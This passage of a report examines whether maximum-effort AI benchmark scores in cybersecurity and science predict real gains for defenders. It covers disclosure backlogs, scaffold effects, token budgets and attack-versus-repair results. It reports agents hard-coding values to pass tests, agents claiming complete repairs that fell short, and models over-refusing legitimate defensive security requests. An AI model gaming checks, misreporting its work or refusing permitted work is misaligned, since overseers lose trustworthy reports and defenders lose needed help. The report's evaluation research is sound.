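Even with the higher count, maintainers had patched only 12% of the reported flaws. This is partly because more than half of the reports appeared in the ledger after early September, so many maintainers may have had less than two months to respond. The 629 patches would be 27% of the roughly 2,300 reports listed in September.

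Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of the company's own findings. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates therefore show that Anthropic, like Cloudflare, had trouble recognising repeats. VulnCheck treats them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic was waiting to report them, but that reading doesn't fit the definition.

VulnCheck's doubts about quality are better supported. Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and includes bugs that were already known or that maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, said 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical,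 while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

### Why more compute doesn't shorten the wait

A project can fix flaws only as fast as its slowest step allows, whether that is finding them, checking the reports, or reviewing and releasing the patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the dashboard's May totals as 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. From May to November, those totals rose by about 650 reports and 100 patches a month. If agents had found twice as many flaws, maintainers would have had a longer queue but no extra time to work through it.

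Anthropic's own checking is also a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Maintainers who ask for unchecked findings don't have to wait for Anthropic's review, but they have to check the findings themselves. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was receiving so many, according to Cornelißen.

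According to Cloudflare's guide, most of the delay in fixing bugs comes after the agents have finished. For a typical repository of about 30,000 lines, Cloudflare's system can find around 80 distinct bugs and open proposed fixes in roughly 14 hours. The ten or so most urgent fixes take five days to reach the live systems and the rest take 15 to 20 days, so even agents that worked instantly would save less than a day.

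Human review, testing and gradual release take up the remaining time. Cloudflare once let the model write its own patches, and some fixed the original bug but broke other code. Its system now runs tests on every patch, and a person must approve each one. Full regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything else, can take a day, so a firm that promises fixes within two hours would have to skip them. A patch that stops the reported crash may still leave the underlying flaw in place, as in the PatchBench results.

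A better scaffold can still reduce the work each report creates by removing duplicates and supplying a working test and a draft patch. Cornelißen's small project, KIberschutz, checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. It has reported 120 findings in 15 open-source projects, or eight per project, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Anthropic's average is close, at 7.5 reports per project, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. The checking may have helped, but KIberschutz may also have chosen more responsive projects or given them more time.

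Companies can often patch their own software faster because they control the staff and the release schedule. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. In November, Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Neither figure is a share of known flaws fixed, so they can't be compared directly with the 12% for open-source projects.

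## Scientific tasks

Two of the cyber findings also hold for scientific work done on a computer. The same model can score far higher in one scaffold than in another, and an off-the-shelf agent sometimes beats the specialised one. Larger token budgets help on some expert questions but not on others. These measurements cover research code and expert questions but not the planning or support of laboratory work, so they can't show how much performance a public-health laboratory would lose by using default tools.

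Most of the evidence on scaffolds comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs the same models in several scaffolds and publishes accuracy and cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. The team later added more models but has since paused, according to the leaderboard's *SciCode* page, so its newest results for scientific tasks are from late 2025. HAL's costs exclude the discount providers give for rereading stored text, so they are probably too high for long runs.

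### Reproducing published results

CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks based on papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives a paper's code and data, installs the required software, runs the code, and answers questions about the results. HAL first used two scaffolds: CORE-Agent, which has prompts written for this kind of task, and a generalist agent, which uses the same prompts and tools on every benchmark and acts by writing Python code. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the HAL team, then submitted a scaffold that runs Claude Code.

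These are the accuracy and total cost of single runs from HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Generalist | Claude Code |
| - | - | - | - |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2%, $169 | 33.3%, $127 | 77.8%, $87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8%, $97 | 33.3%, $85 | 62.2%, $68 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1%, $412 | 35.6%, $375 | 42.2%, $332 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.3%, $107 | 22.2%, $58 | Not run |
| o4-mini, high effort | 26.7%, $61 | 35.6%, $45 | Not run |

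Opus 4.5 solved 35 tasks (77.8%) in Claude Code, a commercial product, and 19 in CORE-Agent, a specialised scaffold. The difference is far too large to be chance. A laboratory using Claude Code would therefore have done much better than the CORE-Agent score suggested, though it might not have matched 77.8% exactly, because Carlini ran Claude Code through his own script. The cost per success was also lower in Claude Code, at $2.49 compared with $8.89 in CORE-Agent.

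The HAL team then checked the failures by hand. Its December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, explains that the automatic grader had rejected answers with tiny rounding differences, and that some questions allowed more than one valid reading. One task had become impossible because a web address in the original code no longer worked. After the corrections, Claude Code scored 95%, failing 2 of 44 tasks. The leaderboard has no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so the uncorrected scores, 78% for Claude Code and 42% for CORE-Agent, remain the fairer comparison of scaffolds.

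The team doesn't know why Claude Code did so well. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models for it, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weak models and hindered strong ones. Tuning the 4.5 models can't be the whole explanation, because the older Sonnet 4 also did better in Claude Code, scoring 47% against 33% in its best CORE-Agent run. Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, but only by four tasks, which could be chance. By contrast with these large gains, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant advantage for either product on mostly software tasks.

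CORE-Agent's advantage over the generalist was less consistent. Kapoor and colleagues found that CORE-Agent was ahead in 9 of 12 comparisons, but with o4-mini at high effort, the generalist solved four more tasks at lower cost.

Researchers disagree about whether the ranking of models on CORE-Bench Hard would stay the same under a different scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) estimates how similar model rankings are between scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of HAL's nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard had the highest estimate, 0.85, and a web-browsing benchmark had the lowest, 0.15. But of the four models run with both the CORE-Agent and Claude Code scaffolds, Opus 4.1 ranked first with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code.

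Both findings can be right. Most of the CORE-Bench data compares CORE-Agent with the generalist, and HAL's researchers built both on the same software library, so similar rankings are not very surprising. A laboratory choosing a model for Claude Code should give more weight to the direct results, even though there are only four. Hardy and colleagues also estimate an 84% probability that, across HAL, success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. Two scaffolds with the same overall score may therefore reproduce different papers.

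Reproducing a paper in practice can be harder than the benchmark. The HAL team chose only code that ran in under 45 minutes and asked for particular results instead of the whole paper, so an agent that scores 95% could still struggle with a simulation that takes a week.

### Writing research code

Scientists also need agents to write new analyses. ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis and visualisation tasks from 44 published papers. Its own scaffold, Self-Debug, lets the model run its program, read any errors and revise the code. HAL compared it with the generalist, and the *ScienceAgentBench* leaderboard shows Self-Debug ahead on both accuracy and cost for every model that ran in both. These four pairs are typical:

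| Model | Self-Debug | Generalist |
| - | - | - |
| o3, medium effort | 33.3%, $11.69 | 9.8%, $31.08 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 27.5%, $3.95 | 19.6%, $77.32 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 27.5%, $11.18 | 21.6%, $76.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.5%, $7.42 | 6.9%, $68.95 |

With GPT-4.1, each success cost $0.30 in Self-Debug and $9.85 in the generalist. Self-Debug is called specialised, but Claude Code and Codex already run code and read the error messages too. These results are therefore better evidence for using an agent that can test its own code than for building a scaffold for each kind of science.

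SciCode requires harder programs. Its 65 problems come from published research in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, materials science and computational mechanics, and break down into 338 smaller steps. HAL ran three scaffolds: a zero-shot one that only prompts the model for the code, one that also gives it tools, and the generalist scaffold.

| Model | Zero-shot | With tools | Generalist |
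| - | - | - | - |
| o4-mini, low effort | 9.2%, $1.74 | 4.6%, $46.30 | 6.2%, $165.90 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 6.2%, $5.37 | 4.6%, $66.20 | 1.5%, $92.10 |
| o3, medium effort | 4.6%, $6.03 | 9.2%, $111.11 | 3.1%, $66.98 |

No combination solved more than 6 of the 65 problems, so the differences in accuracy could easily be chance. Tools and extra steps did not clearly help, and they multiplied the cost by at least ten, a difference too large to be chance. These models are now old, and a model that solved half the problems might make better use of the tools.

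More reasoning effort improved scores on some scientific tasks but not others. High effort raised o4-mini's score in the generalist scaffold from 7 to 16 of the 45 CORE-Bench tasks. In the Self-Debug scaffold, o4-mini solved 28 ScienceAgentBench tasks at either effort level, though high effort cost nearly three times as much. Across HAL's nine benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that more effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. But their "high" setting gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result is a poor guide to the highest effort levels in current products.

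An agent can also get a correct score with work that a scientist would reject. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of agents' runs on three benchmarks and checked a sample by hand. On two of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass the tests instead of calculating them. A researcher who reused such a program on new data could get the same values.

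In the same analysis, agents that checked their work, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Some of that difference may arise because easier tasks give agents more opportunity to check. Roughly 40% of failed runs had faults in the environment, such as crashing browsers or missing files. Laboratories might see fewer of these failures on well-maintained computers and more with old, poorly documented software.

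### Where the hundredfold difference comes from

In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's results for 18 models. They report that, in some cases, switching from a generalist to a specialist scaffold gives the same accuracy at about one hundredth of the cost. They estimate that AI prices for a given level of performance fall about tenfold a year, so this saving would equal roughly two years of price declines.

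Gundlach and colleagues do not name the models behind this figure. The SciCode results include one cost gap nearly that large between two agents running the same model. HAL's results page *o4-mini Low (April 2025)* shows that the generalist cost 95 times as much as the zero-shot scaffold. But the agents solved four and six problems, so nearly all of their attempts failed. The saving also came from removing tools and extra steps, which a laboratory could have done without engineering skill by pasting the problem into an ordinary chat window.

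The method of comparison probably explains some of the other large differences. For each scaffold, Gundlach and colleagues drew a curve of the best accuracy any model achieved at each cost. If one curve reaches 30% at $10 and another at $1,000, the two points may belong to different models. They describe cost differences of up to a hundredfold on CORE-Bench Hard, but on the leaderboard no model costs more than about six times as much in one scaffold as in another. The largest difference is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost more in the specialised scaffold. A team that changes only the scaffold is therefore unlikely to see a hundredfold saving on this benchmark.

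Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results depend entirely on the choice of HAL's generalist as the baseline. That baseline was very weak on some tasks. According to HAL's page *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, o3 solved none of a set of 50 software repairs in the generalist and 46% in a scaffold built for the task. The failed run cost $586 and the better one $483. Few laboratories would keep using an agent that did so badly, so the difference in scores between the generalist and the best specialist is not a good estimate of the defender gap.

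The weak baseline also affects their finding that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. The calculation first adjusts for cost, which removes some of the differences between models because stronger models often cost more. The scaffold mattered less than the model among the three competent general agents that Dan and colleagues compared, so the choice of scaffold probably matters most when one of the options is poor.

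Self-Debug helped every model on ScienceAgentBench, but on GAIA, a test of web research and reasoning, switching from the generalist agent to a specialised research agent helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues suggest finding a model's maximum score by trying several scaffolds and reporting the best result. They also warn that specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

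Elaborate scaffolds can also fail to beat simple ones on open research problems. In code evolution, a language model repeatedly changes a program and software keeps the versions that score best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* reports that two simple methods matched or beat more sophisticated systems at finding better mathematical bounds, designing scaffolds and machine learning competitions. For the bounds, the results depended most on the range of possible programs and the expert knowledge in the prompt. A scientist might therefore gain more by describing the problem well than by using a complicated search system.

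### Mathematics, exam and medical questions

In their budget experiments, McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much six models improved on expert questions when given larger budgets than those usually published. The models could run code for FrontierMath's mathematics problems but had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench's medical conversations, which a judge scored against criteria written by physicians.

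| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap in the study | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| FrontierMath | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points (±11.0) | 3.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points (±10.4) | 1.9 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 tokens | 10 million | 0.3 points (±0.4) | 0.03 points |

The first two averages are similar, but the budget rose tenfold on FrontierMath and 78-fold on Humanity's Last Exam, so each doubling raised scores nearly twice as much on FrontierMath. The ranges are wide, with some models gaining far more than 12 points and others very little. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while newer ones generally kept gaining. A research group with an older model might therefore pay for ten times the tokens without getting better results.

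The FrontierMath figure is also the least certain. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, so an average gain of 11.7 points means solving about one and a half more problems. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

Correctness feedback helps explain why larger budgets raised scores on two of the benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the average gain was 11.9 points when the agent learned whether its answers were right and 11.4 when it did not. An agent that can run code can test a formula on small cases or compare two methods, so it may have needed little feedback to use the extra tokens well. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain fell from 15.5 points with feedback to 8.3 without it. A model with no tools can reconsider an answer but has no independent way to test it, and much of the gain seems to have come from being told to try again.

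A scientist with no answer key can expect at most the smaller gain, because the runs without feedback still got credit for right answers that the model later abandoned. Without feedback, five of the six models also stopped improving before reaching 5 million tokens.

On HealthBench, models did better when they could revise their answers but gained almost nothing from a larger budget. The useful revisions are probably short, since all six models' scores had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. A clinic using a similar agent could ask it to reconsider once or twice without paying for a long run, but the clinic would still need someone to choose among the answers.

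Like AISI, McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps most when a model can check and revise its work, and the FrontierMath results fit this explanation. But HealthBench also used a different scoring method and a language model as judge, and they acknowledge that the judge, the scaffold or the limits of the models' knowledge may have kept its curve flat. A stronger test would be to give models medical databases and calculators and check whether the curve then rises.

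### Laboratory and protective work

None of these studies varied the scaffold, number of attempts or budget on laboratory planning, outbreak analysis, diagnostics or the design of vaccines and other countermeasures. Other biology and chemistry evaluations may have done so, but this report does not cover them. The size of the defender gap in this work therefore remains an open question, and it cannot be estimated from the cyber or coding results.

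The closest evidence is indirect. SciCode includes biology and chemistry problems, but HAL reports a single score for all subjects. CORE-Bench includes medical papers, and its tasks resemble one part of outbreak work, rerunning a published model of how a disease spreads. Claude Code scored 95% on CORE-Bench, so an off-the-shelf agent could plausibly do that part well. But when an analyst applies the model to a new outbreak, there is no published result to check the agent's answer against. HealthBench measures the quality of medical conversations, a different skill from designing a diagnostic test or interpreting one for an unfamiliar pathogen.

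Laboratory work also gives slower feedback than code. A program fails within seconds, so an agent can correct it dozens of times in one run. An experiment may take days and use up staff time and materials, so an agent that proposes ten procedures leaves the laboratory to decide which one to try. Extra tokens might still help the agent search the literature or catch a mistake in a calculation. To measure the benefit, evaluators could give one model the same protective tasks in a default product and in a tuned scaffold, at two stated budgets. Specialists could then grade the plans without knowing which set-up produced them. Where possible, the evaluators should also have some of the plans carried out, because a specialist can approve a procedure that later fails.

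## Can a maximum-effort score be read as a gain for defenders?

Suppose a company announces that its new model solved 92% of a set of hacking tasks in a maximum-effort test. A security team that takes this as good news for its own work is relying on four premises:

1. The model solved these tasks in the test.
2. Defensive work needs the same skills.
3. Defenders can run the model under similar conditions.
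4. Success on a task leads to better protection.

Even if all four hold, the score doesn't measure how much the model helps a defending team, because that also depends on how well the team does without it. A team whose scanners and reviewers already catch most flaws has less to gain than one that has never looked for them.

### Did the model solve the tasks?

An agent that passes a test has usually solved the task, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent can reach the right answer through a shortcut, and NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating. *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working attacks, uses two AI judges to check whether each successful exploit relied on the intended flaw or an unrelated bug. The judges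 agreed on 94% of 313 tasks.

A task can also count as solved after a single success. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that one success under favourable conditions shows a task is feasible but is a poor guide to a typical attempt. The long, realistic tests they recommend also let people step in when an agent gets stuck, but a team that leaves an agent running overnight has nobody to do this. In their own test, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention after it forgot where some credentials were.

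### Does defence need the same skills?

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave agents the same 209 published memory flaws to attack and to repair, with the same crash information for both jobs. A repair passed if the program still built and the known exploit no longer worked. The table shows how many of the 209 each agent attacked and repaired successfully:

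| Model and agent | Attacks | Repairs | Repair minus attack |
| - | - | - | - |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 | 178 | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 | 120 | −22.5 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 | 175 | +6.7 points |

GPT-5.3-Codex's lead in repairs could be due to chance. The two OpenCode rows are more useful to compare. There, GPT-5.5 had 40 more successful attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex, or 19 percentage points, but only three more repairs, although 34 flaws were still unrepaired. Anyone who saw only the attack scores would have expected a much larger gain for defenders.

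Heldt and colleagues also used five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions. Claude Code with Opus 5 averaged 0.60 out of 1 on attack, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13. But on repair, Sol scored slightly higher than Opus, 0.23 to 0.22. The researchers chose software they knew well, so these five cases may not be typical.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) explains why skill at attacking software may not carry over to defending it. If a file server lets users read files outside the shared folder, an attacker needs to find only one faulty piece of code. The defender has to find and fix every such piece while keeping downloads working. The defender also needs separate evidence that a patch works, whereas a captured flag is itself proof that an attack succeeded.

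Their benchmark tests the defender's side of this directly. It has 250 real code repositories with newly planted flaws of 185 types. The agent receives the code and a description of the system and its threats, but no hint about the flaws or how many places need fixing. A patch passes only if it blocks the exploits and keeps the program's existing functions working.

### Can defenders run the model in the same way?

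Defenders can often afford to. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran commercial and open-source coding agents at high effort, with four attempts of up to an hour on each task. These are three of their eleven results:

| Model and agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | Average cost per attempt |
| - | - | - | - |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
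| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

A small organisation could pay any of these prices. The conditions were still a little better than in routine use, because Claude Code runs Opus 5.5 at medium effort by default and a team would have to write its own description of its system and threats.

Refusals are harder to predict. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Borges, Price and Levinson (2026) studied 2,390 real requests from a US student competition in defending networks. Models refused requests that contained security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. Borges and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent can't reword a refused request as a person can.

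How often a model refuses in a hacking test may be a poor guide to how often it refuses defensive work. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused every hacking attempt, but refusals affected only 5 of its 93 attempts at log investigation.

The user's skill matters too. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that many teams under time pressure handed whole tasks to the AI. Whether this helped depended strongly on expertise. Experts supplied technical detail, while novices wrote poor prompts and sometimes kept asking until an answer looked right.

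### Does a solved task make anyone safer?

This is the weakest of the four premises. Heldt and colleagues looked at periods in which a defending agent had stopped the original exploit and at least one other exploit was available to test. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 such periods, or about 18%. In some of these periods the agent had not finished its work, so finished patches may do better.

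In a harsher experiment, an attacking agent could read each patch before responding. It won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. That figure should be read with caution because a patch that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker, and the rounds were not independent, since they came from continuing sessions. The agents were also poor judges of their own repairs. In 12 reviewed cases from the unpublished environments, an agent reported a complete repair, but 9 of those repairs earned less than full marks.

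A better model doesn't always give better protection either. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) placed defending agents in two simulated networks, of 6 and 30 machines, and let another model attack. As defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 and the mid-range alias2-mini protected the same share of flags under every arrangement, though their costs were very different. Even a perfect patch protects nobody until someone installs it, and maintainers have patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

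### How far the objections go

There is a strong case, then, that a maximum-effort hacking score overstates how much a model helps defenders. The score may come from the best of several automatically checked attempts, whereas an ordinary team runs a default product once and has to confirm the result and install the fix. A model can also get much better at attacking while hardly improving at repair, as the two OpenCode results show.

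One reply is that capable defenders can build their own scaffolds instead of accepting the default product, as Cloudflare and Tenable did. Lin, Jones and colleagues tested another scaffold, ARTEMIS, on a live university network of about 8,000 machines in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. It placed second overall against ten professionals and six other agents, so at least five of those agents did worse. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* concludes that better scaffolding can solve many of the problems agents have with complex tasks. This conclusion comes from ARTEMIS's makers, but the ranking gives it some support.

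Newer models also need less help from specialised scaffolds. On the XBOW web-hacking tasks, plain Codex with GPT-5.5 scored higher than any published result from the scaffolds in the comparison.

A test with a low budget may understate what a well-funded defender can do. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models on two simulated attacks, one on a corporate network and one on an industrial control system. As on AISI's hacking tasks, performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, and the researchers saw no plateau. A bank that spends ten times the tester's budget on attacking a copy of its own network could therefore find more than the published score suggests.

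These replies are convincing about running conditions for an organisation with money and engineers, but much less so for a charity with one IT officer. They also don't affect the fourth premise, because a better scaffold for finding flaws doesn't by itself fix them. A high score is good evidence that a well-equipped team could find more flaws, but weak evidence of how many an ordinary team will have fixed by the end of the year.

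### Do attackers lose as much?

If ordinary conditions lower a defender's results, they might lower an attacker's too. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, ran a randomised trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI chatbots based on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but the gains were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the people with AI access had requests refused.

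RAND then gave the same challenges to an off-the-shelf agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

On these tasks, then, an attacker would have lost nothing by using the default product. But RAND's researchers ran Claude Code themselves, so the study shows what a novice with a working installation could do, and some novices may struggle to set it up. One model also used progress that another had left on the target, which saved time and money, so the totals may be too low. Nobody was defending the systems, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

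Real systems also have built-in protections that a test may leave off. *ExploitGym* repeated its successful attacks with standard protections switched on. Fewer succeeded, but agents still completed 69 tasks, including 12 in the operating system's kernel. Attackers, like defenders, can therefore expect to achieve less in practice than the test score indicates.

#### What a failed attempt costs

An ordinary attacker can usually try again after failing. In December 2025, Irregular published the average cost of a success, including failed runs, on two of its challenges. A model exploited a misused cryptographic scheme in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. The other challenge required the model to move between machines and exploit a publicly known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

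The $965 could easily be too high or too low. The 4.16% success rate matches one success in 24 runs, but Irregular doesn't state the number of runs. If it was one in 24, the true average cost per success could plausibly be between about $190 and $38,000. An attacker could also reduce the cost by giving up sooner. Successful runs on this challenge cost $7.15 on average. If every success came at about that cost, stopping all other runs there would lower the cost per success to about $172.

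A defender with the same agent has a harder job. Suppose a firm runs the agent against its own copy of the system with the cryptographic flaw and wants a 95% chance of finding that flaw. If the runs are independent, the firm needs 175 runs, at a total cost of $667. An attacker who makes one attempt on each of 1,000 firms with equally weak systems spends $3,810 and breaks into about 17. If each of those firms searched separately for the flaw, they would spend $667,000 in total.

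If all 1,000 firms use the same software, however, its maker can spend the $667 once and send everyone the fix, while the attacker still has to break into each firm separately. Defenders gain a great deal from this shared work, as long as the maker does the search and the firms install the update.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* on the attacker's tolerance for failure. They argue that a criminal who wants the most profit from many victims can accept mistakes and failed exploits because another attempt costs almost nothing. That seems right for attacks that cost a few dollars per success, but at $965 per success a criminal would still skip a victim worth $200.

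Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes a 50-person software company that expert attackers used to ignore because they had better targets. The company was safe without being well defended, but cheap agents remove some of that safety. More attacks also produce more alerts for its staff to review. A small attacker and the company may both run Claude Code at its default settings, but only the company has to cover all its systems and check every result.

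#### Attackers with more resources

A government hacking unit has the engineers to build a scaffold and the money for a large token budget, so the maximum-effort score is closer to what it could achieve. But Irregular notes that when the target is a specific live system, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, close the way in or cause political trouble. The unit then needs a high chance of success within very few attempts, so the best guide is a high-budget pass@1, and pass@10 could be badly misleading. The argument by Zhuo and colleagues doesn't apply to this attacker, because they exclude nation-state capabilities.

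A large bank, like the government unit trying to break into it, can build a scaffold and pay for long runs. The bank can also attack a copy of its own network as often as it likes without alerting anyone, so a pass@10 score is more relevant to the bank than to the government unit. The bank's disadvantage is that it must find and close every route the attackers might use.

### Why no single discount factor works

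Multiplying every maximum-effort score by a fixed number, such as 0.75, would give a good estimate of the defender's score only if scores always fell by about the same proportion under ordinary conditions. To test this, one can divide a model's score under ordinary conditions by its score on the same tasks under more generous ones.

A spending cap of $0.80 multiplies Opus 4.8's score by 0.75 on hacking but by 0.97 on log investigations. For GPT-5.5, the larger drop is on investigations, with a factor of 0.91 compared with 0.97 on hacking. A $10 cap multiplies Opus 4.6's score by 0.61 when it has to find and repair flaws, but by 0.98 when it only has to repair them. On the reproduction of scientific papers, replacing the specialised scaffold with Claude Code raises Opus 4.5's score by a factor of 1.84.

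Applying the 0.61 factor to repair alone would predict a score of 52% for Opus 4.6, which scored 84%. Averaging the factors wouldn't help, because the average would depend on which studies were included. Fable 5 scored 0% on hacking and 88.4% on investigations, and no multiplier can turn the first score into the second.

### What testers could report instead

Testers could publish a few more measurements beside the maximum-effort score, so that each defender can look up the conditions closest to its own:

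- An off-the-shelf baseline, with the product's version and default settings.
- pass@1 beside pass@k. On *CWE-bench*, Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-6 Astra over four attempts, but Astra was more consistent, passing all four on 138 tasks against 132 for Opus.
- Scores at several dollar limits, with token counts, since prices change.
- Results without correctness feedback, counting only the answer the agent finally chose.
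- The staff time needed to review each attempt, including the failures.
- A separate defensive test, in which some of the code has no planted flaw. Every task in *CWE-bench* contains one, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent raises a false alarm.

Existing standards cover parts of this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that evaluators report the exact model, scaffold, reasoning budget, repeated trials, costs and how often people intervened, and that they separate work an agent technically completed from work someone else verified. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires a list of the elicitation methods used, partly so that outsiders can judge whether those methods match what a realistic malicious actor could do. Defenders need the same information to judge whether the methods match the tools and budgets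 they ordinarily use.

Here is a filled-in report for an imaginary model, with invented numbers. The tester used 100 hacking tasks and 100 repair tasks, with five attempts at each task. Reviewing each repair attempt takes half an hour, at $80 an hour.

| Set-up and cap per attempt | Hacking, pass@1 | Hacking, pass@5 | Repair, pass@1 | Repair, pass@5 | Model cost per repair | Cost per repair with review |
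| - | - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Tuned scaffold, $25, with feedback | 80% | 92% | Not run | Not run | – | – |
| Tuned scaffold, $25, no feedback | 74% | 87% | 58% | 73% | $17 | $86 |
| Off-the-shelf, $25, no feedback | 63% | 80% | 55% | 71% | $11 | $84 |
| Off-the-shelf, $5, no feedback | 52% | 70% | 52% | 69% | $4 | $81 |
| Off-the-shelf, $1, no feedback | 30% | 48% | 41% | 60% | $2 | $100 |

The announcement would probably give the 92% score for hacking. A team that makes one attempt with the default product and a $5 cap should expect 52%, which is 40 points lower. On repair, the same team would score only 6 points lower than with the tuned scaffold, so building one would be hard to justify for that job.

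The last two columns would also change what a team buys. The $1 cap is the cheapest way to repair a flaw if the team counts only model cost, but the most expensive once review time is included, because staff spend half an hour reviewing each of the many failed attempts.

The main objection to such a report is its cost. Suppose the tuned scaffold averages $10 per attempt and the off-the-shelf agent $6 under the $25 cap, on both kinds of task. The maximum-effort hacking test then costs $5,000. The full report costs $21,000, even though the tester gets the $5 and $1 rows free by rescoring the $25 runs, as Kassianik and colleagues did. Reviewing all 1,000 repair attempts would take 500 hours and add $40,000, so a tester would do better to review and time only 100 of them, which would add $4,000.

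Real defensive tests can be cheaper to run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made 11,000 attempts, which cost about $19,600 in model fees at their reported averages. The larger expense is probably writing the tasks and checking by hand that each grader rejects incomplete patches and accepts good ones. They have published 100 of their tasks with the graders, so another evaluator could make four attempts at each with Opus 5.5 for about $740. A tester with little money could add these attempts to an off-the-shelf run of its existing hacking tasks, which costs $3,000 in the invented example.
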